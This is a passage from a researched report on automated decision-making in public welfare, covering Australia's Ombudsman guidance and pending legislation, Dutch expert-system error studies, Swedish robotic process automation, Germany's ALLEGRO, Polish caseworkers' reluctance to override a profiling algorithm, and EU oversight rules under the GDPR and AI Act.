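The questions on the screen should also come from the rules, and therefore from the law. Colorado's question about whether a client was a "beggar" would have failed this test. Agencies that exchange data also need to agree on definitions of terms, such as the Ombudsman's examples of "spouse" and "income". If the tax office sends Maria's yearly income before tax and the town's rules use monthly income after tax, the result will be wrong even though both systems work as intended.

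### Old versions and hard cases

After a law changes, officials still have to make decisions about earlier periods, so the system should be able to run older versions of its rules. Suppose the income limit for people without a partner rises from €1,400 to €1,450 on 1 July, and in August Maria objects to her payment for May. The town has to apply the May limit, so with her income of €900 she is entitled to €500, not €550.

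It gets harder if the old version also contained a mistake. If the limit stood at €1,040 in May, the town needs the faulty version to explain why it paid her €140, and a corrected version of the May rules to work out the €500. One date per rule isn't enough, because the town has to know both when the limit took effect in law and when staff entered it in the system.

Reading the rules can't show whether the code applies them correctly or how they work together. The Ombudsman, like Citron, therefore recommends testing the system on scenarios with a known outcome. The staff responsible for the policy, not the programmers, should lead the testing and continue it for as long as the system is in use.

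The five rules for Maria's benefit give the wrong result if she lives with her adult son and his girlfriend, and all three eat together and share the bills. Rule 5 prevents the son from counting as Maria's partner, but it doesn't cover his girlfriend. Because the girlfriend is an adult at the same address who shares a household with Maria, she counts as Maria's partner under rule 4, and the town adds the girlfriend's wages to Maria's income.

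People outside the agency are often better at inventing such cases. The Ombudsman suggests letting them review the questions, check rules where lawyers disagree about the law, supply difficult scenarios and try a test version. A tenants' association might point out that flatmates who share a fridge will answer yes to "Do you share a household?" without realising what it costs them. Outsiders can do this only if people without technical training can read the rules. The Dutch group that reviewed student finance found this hard even with the agency's cooperation.

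Under the Freedom of Information Act, most Australian agencies must already publish the rules and guidelines they use for decisions that affect the public. Chaney, an independent member of parliament, wants them to also publish how each system works, including its test results. She accepts that there may be exceptions, for example where applicants could use the information to cheat. An applicant who knows that separate fridge shelves count in their favour might label one before the caseworker's visit.

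### When the rules are already wrong

If staff can't correct an error at once, the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises managers to warn officials and tell them what to do instead. Managers can also switch off the affected part of the system and have a trained official decide by hand. This leaves the facts in the file unchanged, unlike Colorado's workarounds.

The agency must also deal with the decisions it has already sent out. Under the new section on remediation, agencies should prepare for this before they launch the system. They might suspend decisions, remake them one by one, or waive debts for everyone affected. The best choice depends on the error. If the town typed the wrong limit, it can recalculate every payment overnight, but if it never asked the household question, it has to go back to each applicant, some of whom will have moved.

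### May a program exercise discretion?

In 2004 the Administrative Review Council said that decision-making systems are generally suitable only for non-discretionary matters. Where the law leaves a choice, the system may help an official but should not decide. Fejes and Futó later drew a similar distinction.

A law might say that a town "may" accept a late claim in special circumstances. If the town used a program that refused every claim more than 30 days late, its decisions would be consistent, but it would refuse a woman who spent 40 days in a coma just as it would someone who forgot, without anyone considering whether her circumstances were special. In legal terms, the town would have fettered its discretion and ignored a relevant consideration, and a court might set the decision aside.

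The guide defines discretion broadly. It includes provisions that say an official "may" do something, standards such as "fit and proper person", and provisions that require an official to be satisfied of something. Spanish lawyers might treat some of these as questions of interpretation, like force majeure. Small differences in drafting can therefore affect whether the warning applies. If Maria's town must pay when two people do not share a household, the case may fall outside the warning. If the town must be "satisfied" that they do not, the case probably falls within it, although the caseworker would do the same work.

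Australian courts have not clearly decided whether a human must exercise every discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2019 guide left open whether a program may exercise a discretion if it only does so in favour of the person affected. It also left open whether it helps if that person gets advance notice, can respond, and can ask for a human to make or review the decision. The 2025 edition omits these questions and tells agencies to get independent advice first.

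Automating only favourable decisions seems a stronger safeguard than offering human review on request. The town could have a program accept every claim up to 30 days late and send the rest to an official, so nobody would lose a benefit because a program had not accounted for their circumstances. Review on request helps only people who ask for it, and someone who has just come out of a coma may not.

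Parliament can pass a law that lets a computer make a decision. The 2019 edition described an agency's authority as beyond doubt only where legislation specifically allowed automated decisions. That sentence has since been removed, but agencies must now identify their authority both to make the decision and to automate it. A law allowing automation should also name an office-holder with ultimate responsibility, such as the head of the department. This would settle whose decision it is, but might not settle whether a program that takes no account of special circumstances has properly exercised a power to consider them.

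Until a court rules, agencies depend on lawyers' opinions. The New South Wales Ombudsman obtained one on a system at Revenue NSW and used it in *The new machinery of government*, a special report to the state parliament. Publishing the facts behind an opinion helps other agencies compare their own systems with the one described. But an opinion doesn't bind a court, and another lawyer may disagree with it.

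### The general law that Australia still lacks

The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government and a body to monitor them. The Attorney-General's Department responded with a consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*. The consultation ended in January 2025.

In July 2026, the federal government moved to regulate automated decisions, with the Attorney-General leading the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Carolino (2026), in *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*, reports that the government was also considering a framework for such decisions as part of its thinking on AI safety. The law was still being developed. *No more Robodebt* (The Medical Republic, 2026) reports that Chaney told parliament in September that the government had accepted both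 of the commission's recommendations but had not implemented either.

Kate Chaney MP introduced her own bill on 7 September. According to her page *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to disclose where they use automation, give people a right to quick review, and let a human override the system in high-risk decisions. The override would fill a gap in the guide's methods. A machine-written summary on OPAX's bill-tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), adds that the bill would generally prohibit automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. OPAX lists no stage after the bill's introduction and second reading, both on 7 September. A bill from an independent member usually needs the government's support to pass.

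A smaller legal duty starts on 10 December 2026, when privacy policies must describe the kinds of substantially automated decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests, and the kinds of personal information used in them. Maria could then learn from the policy that such a system uses data from the population register, but not which rule had stopped her payment.

### Advice that agencies can ignore

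The guide has no legal force, and its checklist is expressly not mandatory. But some of its content restates binding law, including the rules against fettering a discretion and making decisions without authority. Agencies can mostly choose whether to use the practical methods, such as citing a section for each rule or requiring officials to type their reasons.

AI is subject to stricter rules. The government's policy on AI, last updated in December 2025, requires agencies to name accountable officials and assess the impact of AI tools. Chaney objects that the policy leaves out systems that don't use AI, which she says are the majority and include Robodebt. An agency might therefore have to assess a chatbot that answers questions about a benefit, but not the expert system that decides who gets it. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the OECD definition of AI in the 2025 guide covers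 systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, which, read literally, could include an inference engine.

Chaney also writes that it is unclear whether any department or agency follows the guide. Robodebt began nine years after the first edition, so good advice was available but did not prevent it. There is also little evidence that the methods work. The 2025 edition draws on the experience of the bodies that wrote it, but cites no experiment showing that officials decide better when a screen lists the factors or reminds them to use their judgement.

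A law would not solve all of this, since Robodebt was already unlawful and still ran for years. Chaney therefore considers independent oversight one of the most important parts of her proposal, and wants a body such as the Commonwealth Ombudsman to have the money and powers to check systems before people complain. Complaints can take a long time to have any effect. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman criticised a home care tool whose results assessors are not allowed to change. By then the tool had been in use for nearly a year. Language models have also drastically increased the workload of many bodies that handle complaints, Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

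An auditor could check whether agencies follow the guide without a new law. The auditor could pick twenty systems and ask each agency for the list of rules with their legal sources, the latest test cases, and the audit trails of a few decisions that involved judgement. An agency that follows the guide should have all of these on file.

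## Dutch social assistance: tests of whether an expert system improves officials' decisions

The Australian guide is based on experience rather than experiments. Researchers in the Netherlands had been running experiments since the 1980s in social assistance, the benefit for people with no other means of support. An expert system called Tessec did well in laboratory tests. But when Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson later examined real decisions that officials had made with a similar system, they found 25 legal errors in 30 files.

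### What the official had to get right

Social assistance is the last safety net of Dutch social security. Under the General Assistance Act, a municipality decided who received it and how much. The official handling an application had to apply the act, the municipality's own regulations, court decisions and general administrative law, some of which is unwritten.

Karin, an invented applicant, has a four-year-old son and earns 500 guilders a month from part-time work. Her full benefit would be 1,800 guilders a month. The act allowed an official to disregard part of the earnings of a parent with a child under five. If the official disregards 200 guilders, Karin should get 1,500 a month. An official who overlooks the provision will pay her 1,300.

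Karin also lost an earlier job because she kept arriving late. Before the municipality can cut her benefit as a sanction, the official must weigh circumstances specified in the act. The official must then explain the decision in a letter that Karin can follow. An official who is good at the arithmetic may still get the sanction or the letter wrong.

In a Senate debate of 1994–95, recorded in the government's Officiële bekendmakingen, the Christian Democrat senator Van Gijzen pointed to serious failings in how municipalities carried out the act, as well as fraud and unjustified claims. A revised act took effect in January 1996, and many municipalities had great trouble introducing it. A few years later, the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that municipalities had since invested heavily and were applying the law much better.

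### Tessec works, but nobody buys it

Developers built Tessec in the 1980s to support decisions under the older version of the act. Svensson (2002) reports that several studies showed it could improve those decisions, but municipalities did not adopt it and its development stopped. By the early 2000s, many municipalities were using the newer MR systems, which did the same work and which Svensson considered very similar to Tessec.

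One of these programs, MR-ABW, therefore gives a rough idea of how Tessec must have worked. It asks the official for facts such as the applicant's date of birth and income, and shows an intermediate conclusion after each answer. It then produces a draft report and a draft decision, which the official can edit or print unchanged. The official still has to establish the facts, handle whatever the program doesn't cover, and decide whether the draft is good enough.

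Groothuis classes the early experiments, including two publications on Tessec from 1989 and 1991, as laboratory tests. Such tests are a good way to find out whether a program can help, because researchers can give the same cases to people with and without it and already know the right answers. But the participants usually get the facts in writing, while an official in an office has to get them from the applicant, perhaps with other people waiting.

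Only one of the two generations of software sold, and Svensson attributes this to a change in attitudes towards the role of legislation in the years between. If the programs were so alike, their quality can't explain the difference. *The Use of Legal Expert Systems in Administrative Decision Making* (2002) names three more specific factors: the role of national regulation, the professional status of the officials, and closer scrutiny of municipalities. An official who sees the job as judging what a family needs may find a program that applies articles of law irrelevant or even insulting, but a department that has to prove that every payment was lawful will probably welcome it.

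Maintenance and timing are among the more mundane explanations. Timmer and Rietveld write that most early legal expert systems disappointed because they were difficult and expensive to maintain and their developers paid too little attention to users. A software company developed MR-ABW, and a commercial supplier can spread the cost of maintenance over many customers. The timing was also better because, according to a parliamentary paper in Officiële bekendmakingen, the new act was a good moment for many municipalities to replace software that was often out of date.

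These explanations are compatible with Svensson's, and nobody can easily separate them now. But together they make it doubtful that good test results contributed much to the later success. Municipalities had ignored a program with good results, then bought similar ones when they needed new software and had to account for their decisions.

### Thirty files from one municipality

By the end of the 1990s, about a fifth of Dutch municipalities used MR-ABW every day. In *Expert system support and juridical quality* (2000), Groothuis and Svensson asked whether such systems improve decisions and guarantee that clients are treated correctly. Groothuis later described the study in more detail and believed it was the first to examine extensive use of an expert system for a complex legal task in everyday government work.

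One municipality made 1,145 decisions on first applications in 1999. The study picked 30 of these at random and checked each file against a list of legal requirements. Some requirements concerned the content of the decision, such as the treatment of income. Others concerned the procedure or the wording, mainly whether the letter gave proper reasons. The study found 25 errors, and the manager of the municipality's social security department reviewed them all and agreed with the finding.

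Groothuis also sorted the errors by how much help MR-ABW gave with the task in question.

| Support from the system | Content | Wording | Procedure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Incomplete | 5 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| None | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 5 | 25 |

Fewer than 25 of the 30 decisions may have been wrong, because one file can contain several errors and a badly explained letter may still state the right amount. Even a content error doesn't always change the result, since an official who forgot to weigh Karin's circumstances might have imposed the same sanction after weighing them.

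The single error under full support is hard to interpret as evidence for the program without knowing how many tasks were fully supported. The error rate would be one in 600 if the system fully supported twenty tasks per file, but one in 30 if it fully supported only one. The builders had also probably automated the most clear-cut tasks first, and officials might have done those well without the system.

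Above all, the study had no comparison group. Nobody checked 30 similar files from officials who worked without MR-ABW, or from the same department before it bought the program, so we can't tell whether officials made fewer or more mistakes with it than they would have without it. The study is still useful because it shows which errors remained, and an agency that buys such a program needs to know where to look.

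### Correct rules, wrong decisions

De Bruin, Prakken and colleagues (2002), in *The use of legal knowledge-based systems in public administration*, looked for causes of wrong decisions other than flaws in a knowledge-based system's rules or reasoning. They drew five possible causes from the literature, all in the interaction between the system and its user. They then used this list in a small case study of a Dutch municipality that processed income support claims with such a system.

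In Groothuis's files, the only error under full support concerned the provision for parents of young children. MR-ABW contained the rule and could apply it, but the parent in this case did not benefit from it. Groothuis thinks the official probably answered one of the program's questions incorrectly.

In Karin's case, the official might type her son's year of birth as 1990 instead of 1995, or might think that a question about "children at home" doesn't include a boy who spends half the week with his father. Comparing the date with the population register would catch the typing mistake but not the misunderstanding, because the register entry may be correct. A second official could find the misunderstanding by answering the questions from the same file without seeing the first set of answers. If the two officials often disagree about one question, it probably needs rewriting.

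The sanctions went wrong in another way. MR-ABW supplied a draft text for imposing a sanction but did not help officials weigh the circumstances that the act specified. In five decisions, the officials used the program and skipped the weighing. Karin would have received a properly formatted letter cutting her benefit, although nobody had considered why she kept arriving late. The program could prevent this by withholding the text until the official has recorded the relevant circumstances. A supervisor would still have to read some entries to catch reasons that officials had merely pasted in.

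An official may also never learn the decisive fact. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2006), drawing on Groothuis's dissertation, point out that an expert system can only apply preset rules to the data entered. Suppose Karin was late because her son was in hospital. If no question brings this up and she doesn't know it matters, the file will look complete without it. The best check is for the official to tell Karin about the planned sanction and ask her what happened before deciding.

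The largest group of errors was in the letters. In eleven decisions, the program's draft did not give adequate reasons and the official sent it out uncorrected. Some drafts left out part of the grounds. Others left out important steps in a calculation, so the applicant could not follow it. Karin's letter might give her benefit as 1,800 minus 300, which makes 1,500. She knows she earns 500, so she may think the municipality has made a mistake in her favour and will want the money back.

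A colleague who has not seen the file could test the letter by trying to work out the amount from it. If the colleague can't explain the 300, Karin probably can't either. The municipality should then ask the supplier to correct the standard text, rather than train officials to rewrite it each time, because the correction will improve every later letter that contains it.

The program gave no support for the tasks behind the remaining eight errors, five of which were procedural. A short checklist in the file would help with those, if someone keeps it up to date with the law.

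### Why the officials did not correct the drafts

Groothuis concludes that officials may rely too heavily on an expert system and fail to use their own knowledge. The eleven letters fit this conclusion well, because the officials could edit the drafts in a word processor but did not correct them.

But the officials may not have known that the letters were inadequate. Many people would assume that a lawyer had checked a supplier's standard text. Other officials might have seen the problem but lacked the time to fix it. Training in the risks of over-reliance, which Groothuis recommends, would do little for someone with too many files. Researchers could test these explanations by having the same officials write some letters without a draft. If they left out the same reasons, the cause would be a lack of legal knowledge rather than too much trust in the program. Experiments that give people deliberately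 wrong advice can separate these explanations more clearly than old files can.

The files also can't show how often officials did notice a mistake. Groothuis examined only the decisions that went out, where a corrected draft would look the same as one that was right from the start. A municipality that keeps both the draft and the final version can count the corrections.

Groothuis also recommends studying complaints and court cases and then adjusting the program or the instructions. This works well for the errors in the letters, because confused applicants tend to call, but less well for the sanctions. Karin can't easily complain that the official ignored a provision she has never heard of, and if she accepts the cut, nothing in the file would prompt anyone to review it.

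### Do expert systems secure legal quality?

The main argument that expert systems improve officials' decisions is that they make those decisions more consistent. Groothuis accepts much of this argument and thinks the systems can improve decisions, especially those with complex calculations, and help an agency treat people equally.

In her study of the largely automatic Dutch housing system, she found no content errors in 200 files, which supports her view. Officials made two typing mistakes when entering data, but neither changed the amount. She found eight content errors in only 30 social assistance files, where an official took part in every decision.

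The difference between the two studies probably comes more from the two laws than from any general difference between people and computers. The housing rules left no room for judgement, but the sanction provision in the General Assistance Act required someone to weigh circumstances. A program that imposed sanctions by itself would have skipped that step every time, so the studies do not show that municipalities should remove officials from these decisions.

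The sample is also small. Five of the 30 decisions had a faulty sanction, which would mean about 190 across the municipality in a year, but with so few files the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 380. All 30 files came from one department, whose staff may have been better or worse trained than staff elsewhere. The decisions date from 1999, and both the law and the software have changed since.

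The Tessec experiments and the 1999 files are therefore more compatible than they first seem. A program can help officials decide better under test conditions, and officials who use one every day can still issue many flawed decisions. Neither result shows how much an average municipality gained by buying a program. Measuring that would have required introducing the program in some departments before others and checking the same kinds of files in both groups.

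### The systems in use now

Dutch municipalities still use rule-based programs for social assistance, now under the Participation Act. According to a September 2025 entry in the Algorithm Register's *Social Domain* series, about 80 municipalities use one supplier's program. The entry describes the risks as small because the official may always depart from the program's suggestions.

In 2024, the town of Doesburg wrote in its entry under the Algorithm Register's *Social Domain* heading that the program generates "a legally correct and complete decision and report" and that the risks are negligible, partly because staff can intervene. Officials could also intervene in 1999, and eleven inadequate letters still went out. The newer program may well produce better letters, but the fact that staff can change a text doesn't show that they read it carefully.

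Rijswijk is more cautious and warns in its *Process Knowledge Support* entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in January 2026, that staff should not use the system as a substitute for their own assessment. The municipality trains staff, carries out spot checks and audits, and regularly checks that the rules are correct and up to date.

In Rijswijk, the official enters the facts, the program proposes an outcome, and the official checks the proposal and decides whether to accept it. The program then records the decision and drafts the report or letter. The entry lists no separate step for checking that draft, though, and in 1999 most of the errors under incomplete support were in the letters. Rijswijk's spot checks could cover the drafts if the person doing them reads what the applicant received as well as the official's decision.

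## Social assistance in Sweden and Germany: caseworkers who work alongside the system

The Dutch officials who used MR-ABW typed in the facts and received a draft decision. In some Swedish municipalities, software now collects some of the facts as well as proposing a decision, which a caseworker then reviews. In German job centres, the caseworker still gathers and judges the facts before the software, ALLEGRO, calculates the benefit. Both countries generally leave the decision to a person, but caseworkers in the two systems know different things about the applicant when they approve it.

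### Robots that use the caseworker's screens

Social assistance is the last safety net in Sweden too. Municipalities run it, and the law requires caseworkers to assess each applicant's circumstances individually. *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 10% of municipalities (29 of 290) use robotic process automation for this work.

The "robot" is a program that operates other programs through the same screens that staff use. It can copy an income figure from one system and paste it into another, so the municipality doesn't have to replace its existing software. In her dissertation, *Configuring Casework* (2025), Nora Germundsson describes robots that use simple if-then rules to mimic what caseworkers do. That makes them a basic kind of expert system, though many of the rules probably concern which field to fill in rather than what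 the law requires. To compare the rules with the statute, a lawyer would first have to separate the legal rules from those about filling in fields.

The rules can differ between municipalities. In one programme, the consultancy PwC built a system for each local authority, starting with 12 and then adding 13 more, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities introduce robots to help social workers*.

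A project description, Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance*, sets out the usual division of work. The robot carries out part of the investigation and submits a proposal, which a social worker may review. Take Elin, an invented applicant who earns 4,000 kronor a month and pays 6,000 in rent. Suppose the National Benefit Standard, which sets amounts for ordinary costs such as food and clothes, allows her another 5,000. She also asks for 2,000 kronor for glasses, which the standard doesn't cover. Her application might go through these steps:

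1. Elin fills in an online form with her income, her rent and the request for glasses.
2. The robot copies her answers into the case management system and adds information from other registers.
3. It adds 5,000 and 6,000, subtracts 4,000, and proposes a payment of 7,000.
4. A caseworker reviews the proposal and considers whether Elin needs the glasses.
5. The caseworker makes the decision, and the municipality pays.

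During the review, the caseworker can correct a figure, ask Elin for more information or reject the proposal. But suppose 1,000 kronor of the income listed on the form was her sister's share of a phone bill. The caseworker might find this out by talking to Elin, but has little reason to ask if they see only the finished sum, because every figure matches a document.

Offices also differ in how much they check. *Translating Robotic Process Automation in Social Work* (Ranerup, 2020) compared two Swedish cases that differed in how much the office trusted applicants and what it left to the caseworker. If an office accepts what applicants enter without checking it, an honest mistake on the form ends up in the proposal.

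The municipality of Trelleborg went further and automated the whole process. The Local Government Act let a committee delegate its decisions to an employee, but according to AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decisions, only Trelleborg and its lawyers thought this included a robot. State agencies have been free to automate decisions since a different law changed in 2018, and they now grant parental benefits, for example, without human involvement.

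### Less generous decisions after the robot arrived

Supporters hoped the robots would relieve caseworkers of paperwork and make decisions more transparent and legally secure. Some worried that software built around standard amounts would also standardise decisions that caseworkers are supposed to make case by case.

Stockholm University's project was designed to measure approval rates, payment levels and variation between decisions. Stranz and colleagues collected 800 cases from four medium-sized municipalities, half from before the robot was introduced and half from after. If the sample was divided evenly between municipalities, each had 100 cases per period.

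Decisions were far less generous after the robot was introduced, but an application's outcome was not significantly related to whether the robot was used. Both can be true because the municipalities did not use the robot for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that caseworkers approved 80 of every 100 applications before the change and 65 of every 100 afterwards, whether or not the robot had processed the file.

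In *Automating Social Assistance* (2024), a companion article based on the same number of applications, Germundsson and Stranz look for the cause in how municipalities reorganised work when they introduced the robot. For example, an office might move applicants from a caseworker who knew them to a pool of staff who take whichever file comes next. That would affect all applicants, including those whose files the robot did not handle.

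The change was especially large for requests outside the National Benefit Standard, and such a request strongly predicted a refusal. Elin would probably still get her 7,000 kronor, but before the change she would have had a better chance of getting the glasses.

The robot therefore did not standardise decisions in the way people had feared. Individual assessments still needed a caseworker. But requests that depend on them were worst affected, and the effect on Elin is much the same whether software or a new way of organising the office caused it. Whether decisions became more alike is a separate question, because all the caseworkers in an office could become stricter and still disagree as often as before.

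The comparison has weaknesses. All four municipalities introduced a robot, so none shows what would have happened without one. A tighter budget in the same period could also have made decisions less generous. The robot's cases were not selected at random, since its use varied with applicants' country of birth, their age and how long they had received assistance. If offices gave it the simplest cases, those should have had better results than the rest, so equal results could hide a harmful effect.

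Interviews give some support to the explanation about reorganisation. *Reducing Administration?* (2024), by Germundsson, Stranz and Bergmark, reports group interviews in four municipalities, where caseworkers described organisational changes and a more instrumental approach to clients' situations. Germundsson also interviewed people at national and local level for *Configuring Social Assistance* (2024). Interviewees presented the robot as a simple way to give caseworkers more time for clients, but local staff said it was difficult to introduce and had modest results. She concludes that offices end up arranging their casework around the little the robot can do.

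Ranerup and Henriksen (2022), in *Digital Discretion*, take a more positive view of automation's effect on caseworkers' discretion in a Swedish case. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Stockholm findings. A caseworker who no longer copies figures may have more time to consider Elin's request for glasses, yet work in an office that now expects staff to refuse such requests.

### What German caseworkers enter in ALLEGRO

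German job centres pay the country's most basic unemployment benefit. In *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare*, Currie and Stewart studied how the centres administered it in 2019, when it was called ALG II. Germany has since reformed the benefit.

The federal employment agency first used software from the outside company T-Systems, but the software was expensive and prone to errors. The agency then developed a replacement, ALLEGRO, in-house with specialists on short contracts. High staff turnover delayed the work by two years, and the system went into use in 2014. About a third of municipalities chose not to use the agency's software in their job centres.

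A caseworker starts by calling up the information the agency already has about the applicant, which ALLEGRO retrieves from a central database. The documents are in an electronic file. The caseworker then enters income, savings and household details. Some entries are straightforward, such as a pension, which ALLEGRO deducts from the benefit.

Other entries require judgement. A home that applicants own and live in doesn't count as an asset if it is "appropriate". If it is too large or expensive, they must sell it and live off the proceeds before they can get the benefit. Petra, an invented applicant, is a widow who lives alone in the four-room flat where she brought up her children. If the caseworker considers the flat appropriate, ALLEGRO leaves it out of her assets and calculates a benefit. If not, Petra gets nothing until she has sold her home and used up the money.

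Maria's household question also comes up in Germany. The income of a partner who lives with the applicant reduces the benefit, and applicants have to prove what kind of relationship they have with the person they live with. An applicant who can't show that a flatmate isn't a partner may therefore receive less money.

ALLEGRO calculates whether the applicant is eligible and for how much. The caseworker checks the result, and sometimes a colleague does too. Other programs then put together a decision of up to 50 pages, send it to the applicant and start the payment. The caseworker who approved the amount may never read the decision, so letters as inadequate as those Groothuis found in the Netherlands could go out in Germany too.

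An applicant who thinks the decision is wrong can dispute it in person at the job centre. Caseworkers are supposed to consider special circumstances earlier, when they enter the facts. Under the German principle of individual case justice (*Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*), they must find out whether someone is entitled to help beyond the standard rate. Recipients won this right to individual assessment in a series of court cases. This right has restricted automation, but it also requires the agency to collect and keep more information about each person.

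Data from other agencies can raise doubts about a claim later. Every three months, a separate system compares benefit records with those of the pension insurance fund to find people who receive both kinds of payment. An employee has to look at each case, so a match does not stop the payment by itself. Well and colleagues could not establish whether front-line staff can challenge such data if they suspect an error.

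### Discretion that can also work against the applicant

Well and colleagues conclude that ALLEGRO leaves caseworkers "strong discretion", meaning a wide range of options that lets them consider each person's circumstances. People control both what goes into the system and what comes out. A caseworker, not the software, decides whether to impose a sanction by cutting someone's benefit if they miss appointments or send too few job applications.

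This conclusion rests on 30 legal and administrative documents (including user manuals), about a dozen newspaper reports, and six interviews of roughly an hour each with two employees of the agency's automation department, a business consultant, one job centre employee and two benefit recipients. The agency refused interviews with its developers, and its staff may not have felt free to talk about problems. Well and colleagues therefore offer their findings as hypotheses. The documents are good evidence of how the agency meant the process to work, but an interview with one job centre employee can't show how thousands of caseworkers use their discretion.

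The case for strong discretion is also more convincing for the inputs than for the amount. Petra's caseworker can decide that her flat is appropriate, but being able to approve ALLEGRO's calculation does not mean being able to replace it. There would usually be no lawful reason to replace it, because the law sets the rates.

The two recipients, however, said that documents had gone missing and that staff had pressed them not to apply for help they were entitled to. Recipients and agency employees both said that job centres do not actively tell applicants what they can claim.

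If nobody tells Petra about an extra payment, nobody will enter it in ALLEGRO. A prompt of the kind the Australian guide recommends could help. Before calculating anything, ALLEGRO could show the caseworker questions about the most common extra needs and record the answers.

### When staff can say no to the system

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025, *Journal of European Social Policy*) examines why caseworkers who can correct a system may still rarely do so. Earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human thinking, including automation bias. This study looks at the conditions in which staff worked in Polish job centres, which had to use a profiling algorithm from 2014 to 2019. The algorithm sorted unemployed people into groups by scoring their answers to a questionnaire, and each person's group determined which employment programmes they could join.

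She identifies four things that affect how well staff can oversee such a system: policy, the organisation, the staff's professionalism and the technology. The influence of policy and the organisation is clearest in the Polish experience.

Staff could change the algorithm's result, but early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. They were usually too busy to consider the decision in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Accepting the result took no extra work, and they could blame the computer if it was wrong.

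Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it. The reasons included an ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, managers' interpretation of the policy and working conditions. Some staff also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it, so the 99% of results officially left unchanged must include some that staff disagreed with.

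The algorithm's effect also varied widely between job centres, although they all used the same tool. In many areas its result was in practice the final decision, while in others staff treated it as one part of a broader assessment. AlgorithmWatch attributes the difference partly to local organisational culture.

Managers can therefore help make oversight work by giving caseworkers enough time to open the file and read the evidence behind a result, and by making clear that nobody will get into trouble for a reasonable correction. They may also help by occasionally asking staff to justify a result they accepted, so that correcting the system isn't the only choice that creates extra work.

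Staff also need enough knowledge to form their own view. TechDispatch (2025), a European data protection paper on human oversight, lists the necessary expertise among the requirements for operators. But *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a policy brief from the AUTO-WELF project in eight countries including Sweden and Germany, reports that as welfare is automated, many caseworkers lose some of their specialist knowledge and take on extra tasks and stress. An office may rely on experienced staff to notice the system's mistakes, but ten years later their successors may never have calculated a benefit themselves.

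The Polish findings only partly apply to benefit calculations. A Swedish caseworker can check Elin's 7,000 kronor with the rules and a calculator, but how employable someone is can't be worked out exactly from a statute. Lack of time and fear of supervisors would still matter in both settings.

More corrections are not always better. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020), by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that critics of the earlier Polish system, which relied on staff assessments, said it lacked transparency, led to different policies in different areas and favoured more skilled applicants. A manager who encourages corrections should also check who benefits from them.

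### What each caseworker knows and may change

| | Swedish municipality with a robot | German job centre with ALLEGRO |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the facts | The robot gathers some of them | The caseworker, with help from a central database |
| When the caseworker exercises judgement | Mostly after the robot has made a proposal | Mostly while entering the facts |
| What the caseworker can change | The facts, the proposal and the answer to requests outside the standard | The entries, including those on property and household |
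| What the caseworker may miss | Something about the applicant that is not in the file | A misunderstanding of their own |

The German caseworker probably knows the applicant better when approving the result. Petra's caseworker has had to think about her flat, and may have seen photographs of it or talked to her about moving. But if the caseworker misunderstood the rule on appropriate housing, probably only a colleague's independent answer would reveal the mistake.

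In Sweden, the reviewer looks at the robot's work afresh but may know little more than what the robot collected. To address this, an office could have caseworkers phone a random selection of applicants before approving the proposals. If the calls often changed the amount, the office would know that its paper review was missing relevant information.

Renewals may bring Germany closer to the Swedish arrangement. Recipients have to reapply every six to twelve months and have been able to do so online since 2019. If nothing has changed, the system can process most of the renewal automatically, and the agency was lobbying for permission to automate it completely. But people can't always tell whether a change matters. Petra might take in a lodger who, after a few months, eats with her every evening and pays for half the shopping. She could tick "no changes" in good faith, and no caseworker would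 have a reason to ask about the lodger.

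## Laws that require a human check, and experiments on whether people notice wrong advice

In German job centres and most Swedish municipalities that use robots, software prepares the decision and a person approves it. Two EU laws affect what that person must be able to do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions made by machines alone. The AI Act of 2024 requires that people can oversee certain AI systems, although this duty does not yet apply to benefits. Both laws rely on people noticing when a machine's result is wrong. Research on whether they do is mixed, and much of it concerns software that makes predictions instead of applying written rules.

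### What the two laws ask for

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing Maria's supplement would have such an effect. The right applies whatever the technology, so it covers a simple script as well as an expert system. The article has several exceptions, and Green (2022) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the Netherlands and Germany have separate requirements for particular public and private settings.

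Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". If Maria's caseworker glances at the screen and clicks "approve", a person has taken part, but barely. In guidance that Green quotes, European data protection authorities want oversight to be more than "a token gesture", and the British regulator says a decision still falls under Article 22 if a person only rubber-stamps the result. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the result, and should weigh it alongside all the other information. The guidance doesn't define precisely how much checking is enough.

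The AI Act starts with the design of the system. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
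- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an agency using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The agency must also tell people when the system is helping to decide about them, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months would be far too short for Dutch student finance, where the agency has to revise decisions based on checks it made over more than a decade.

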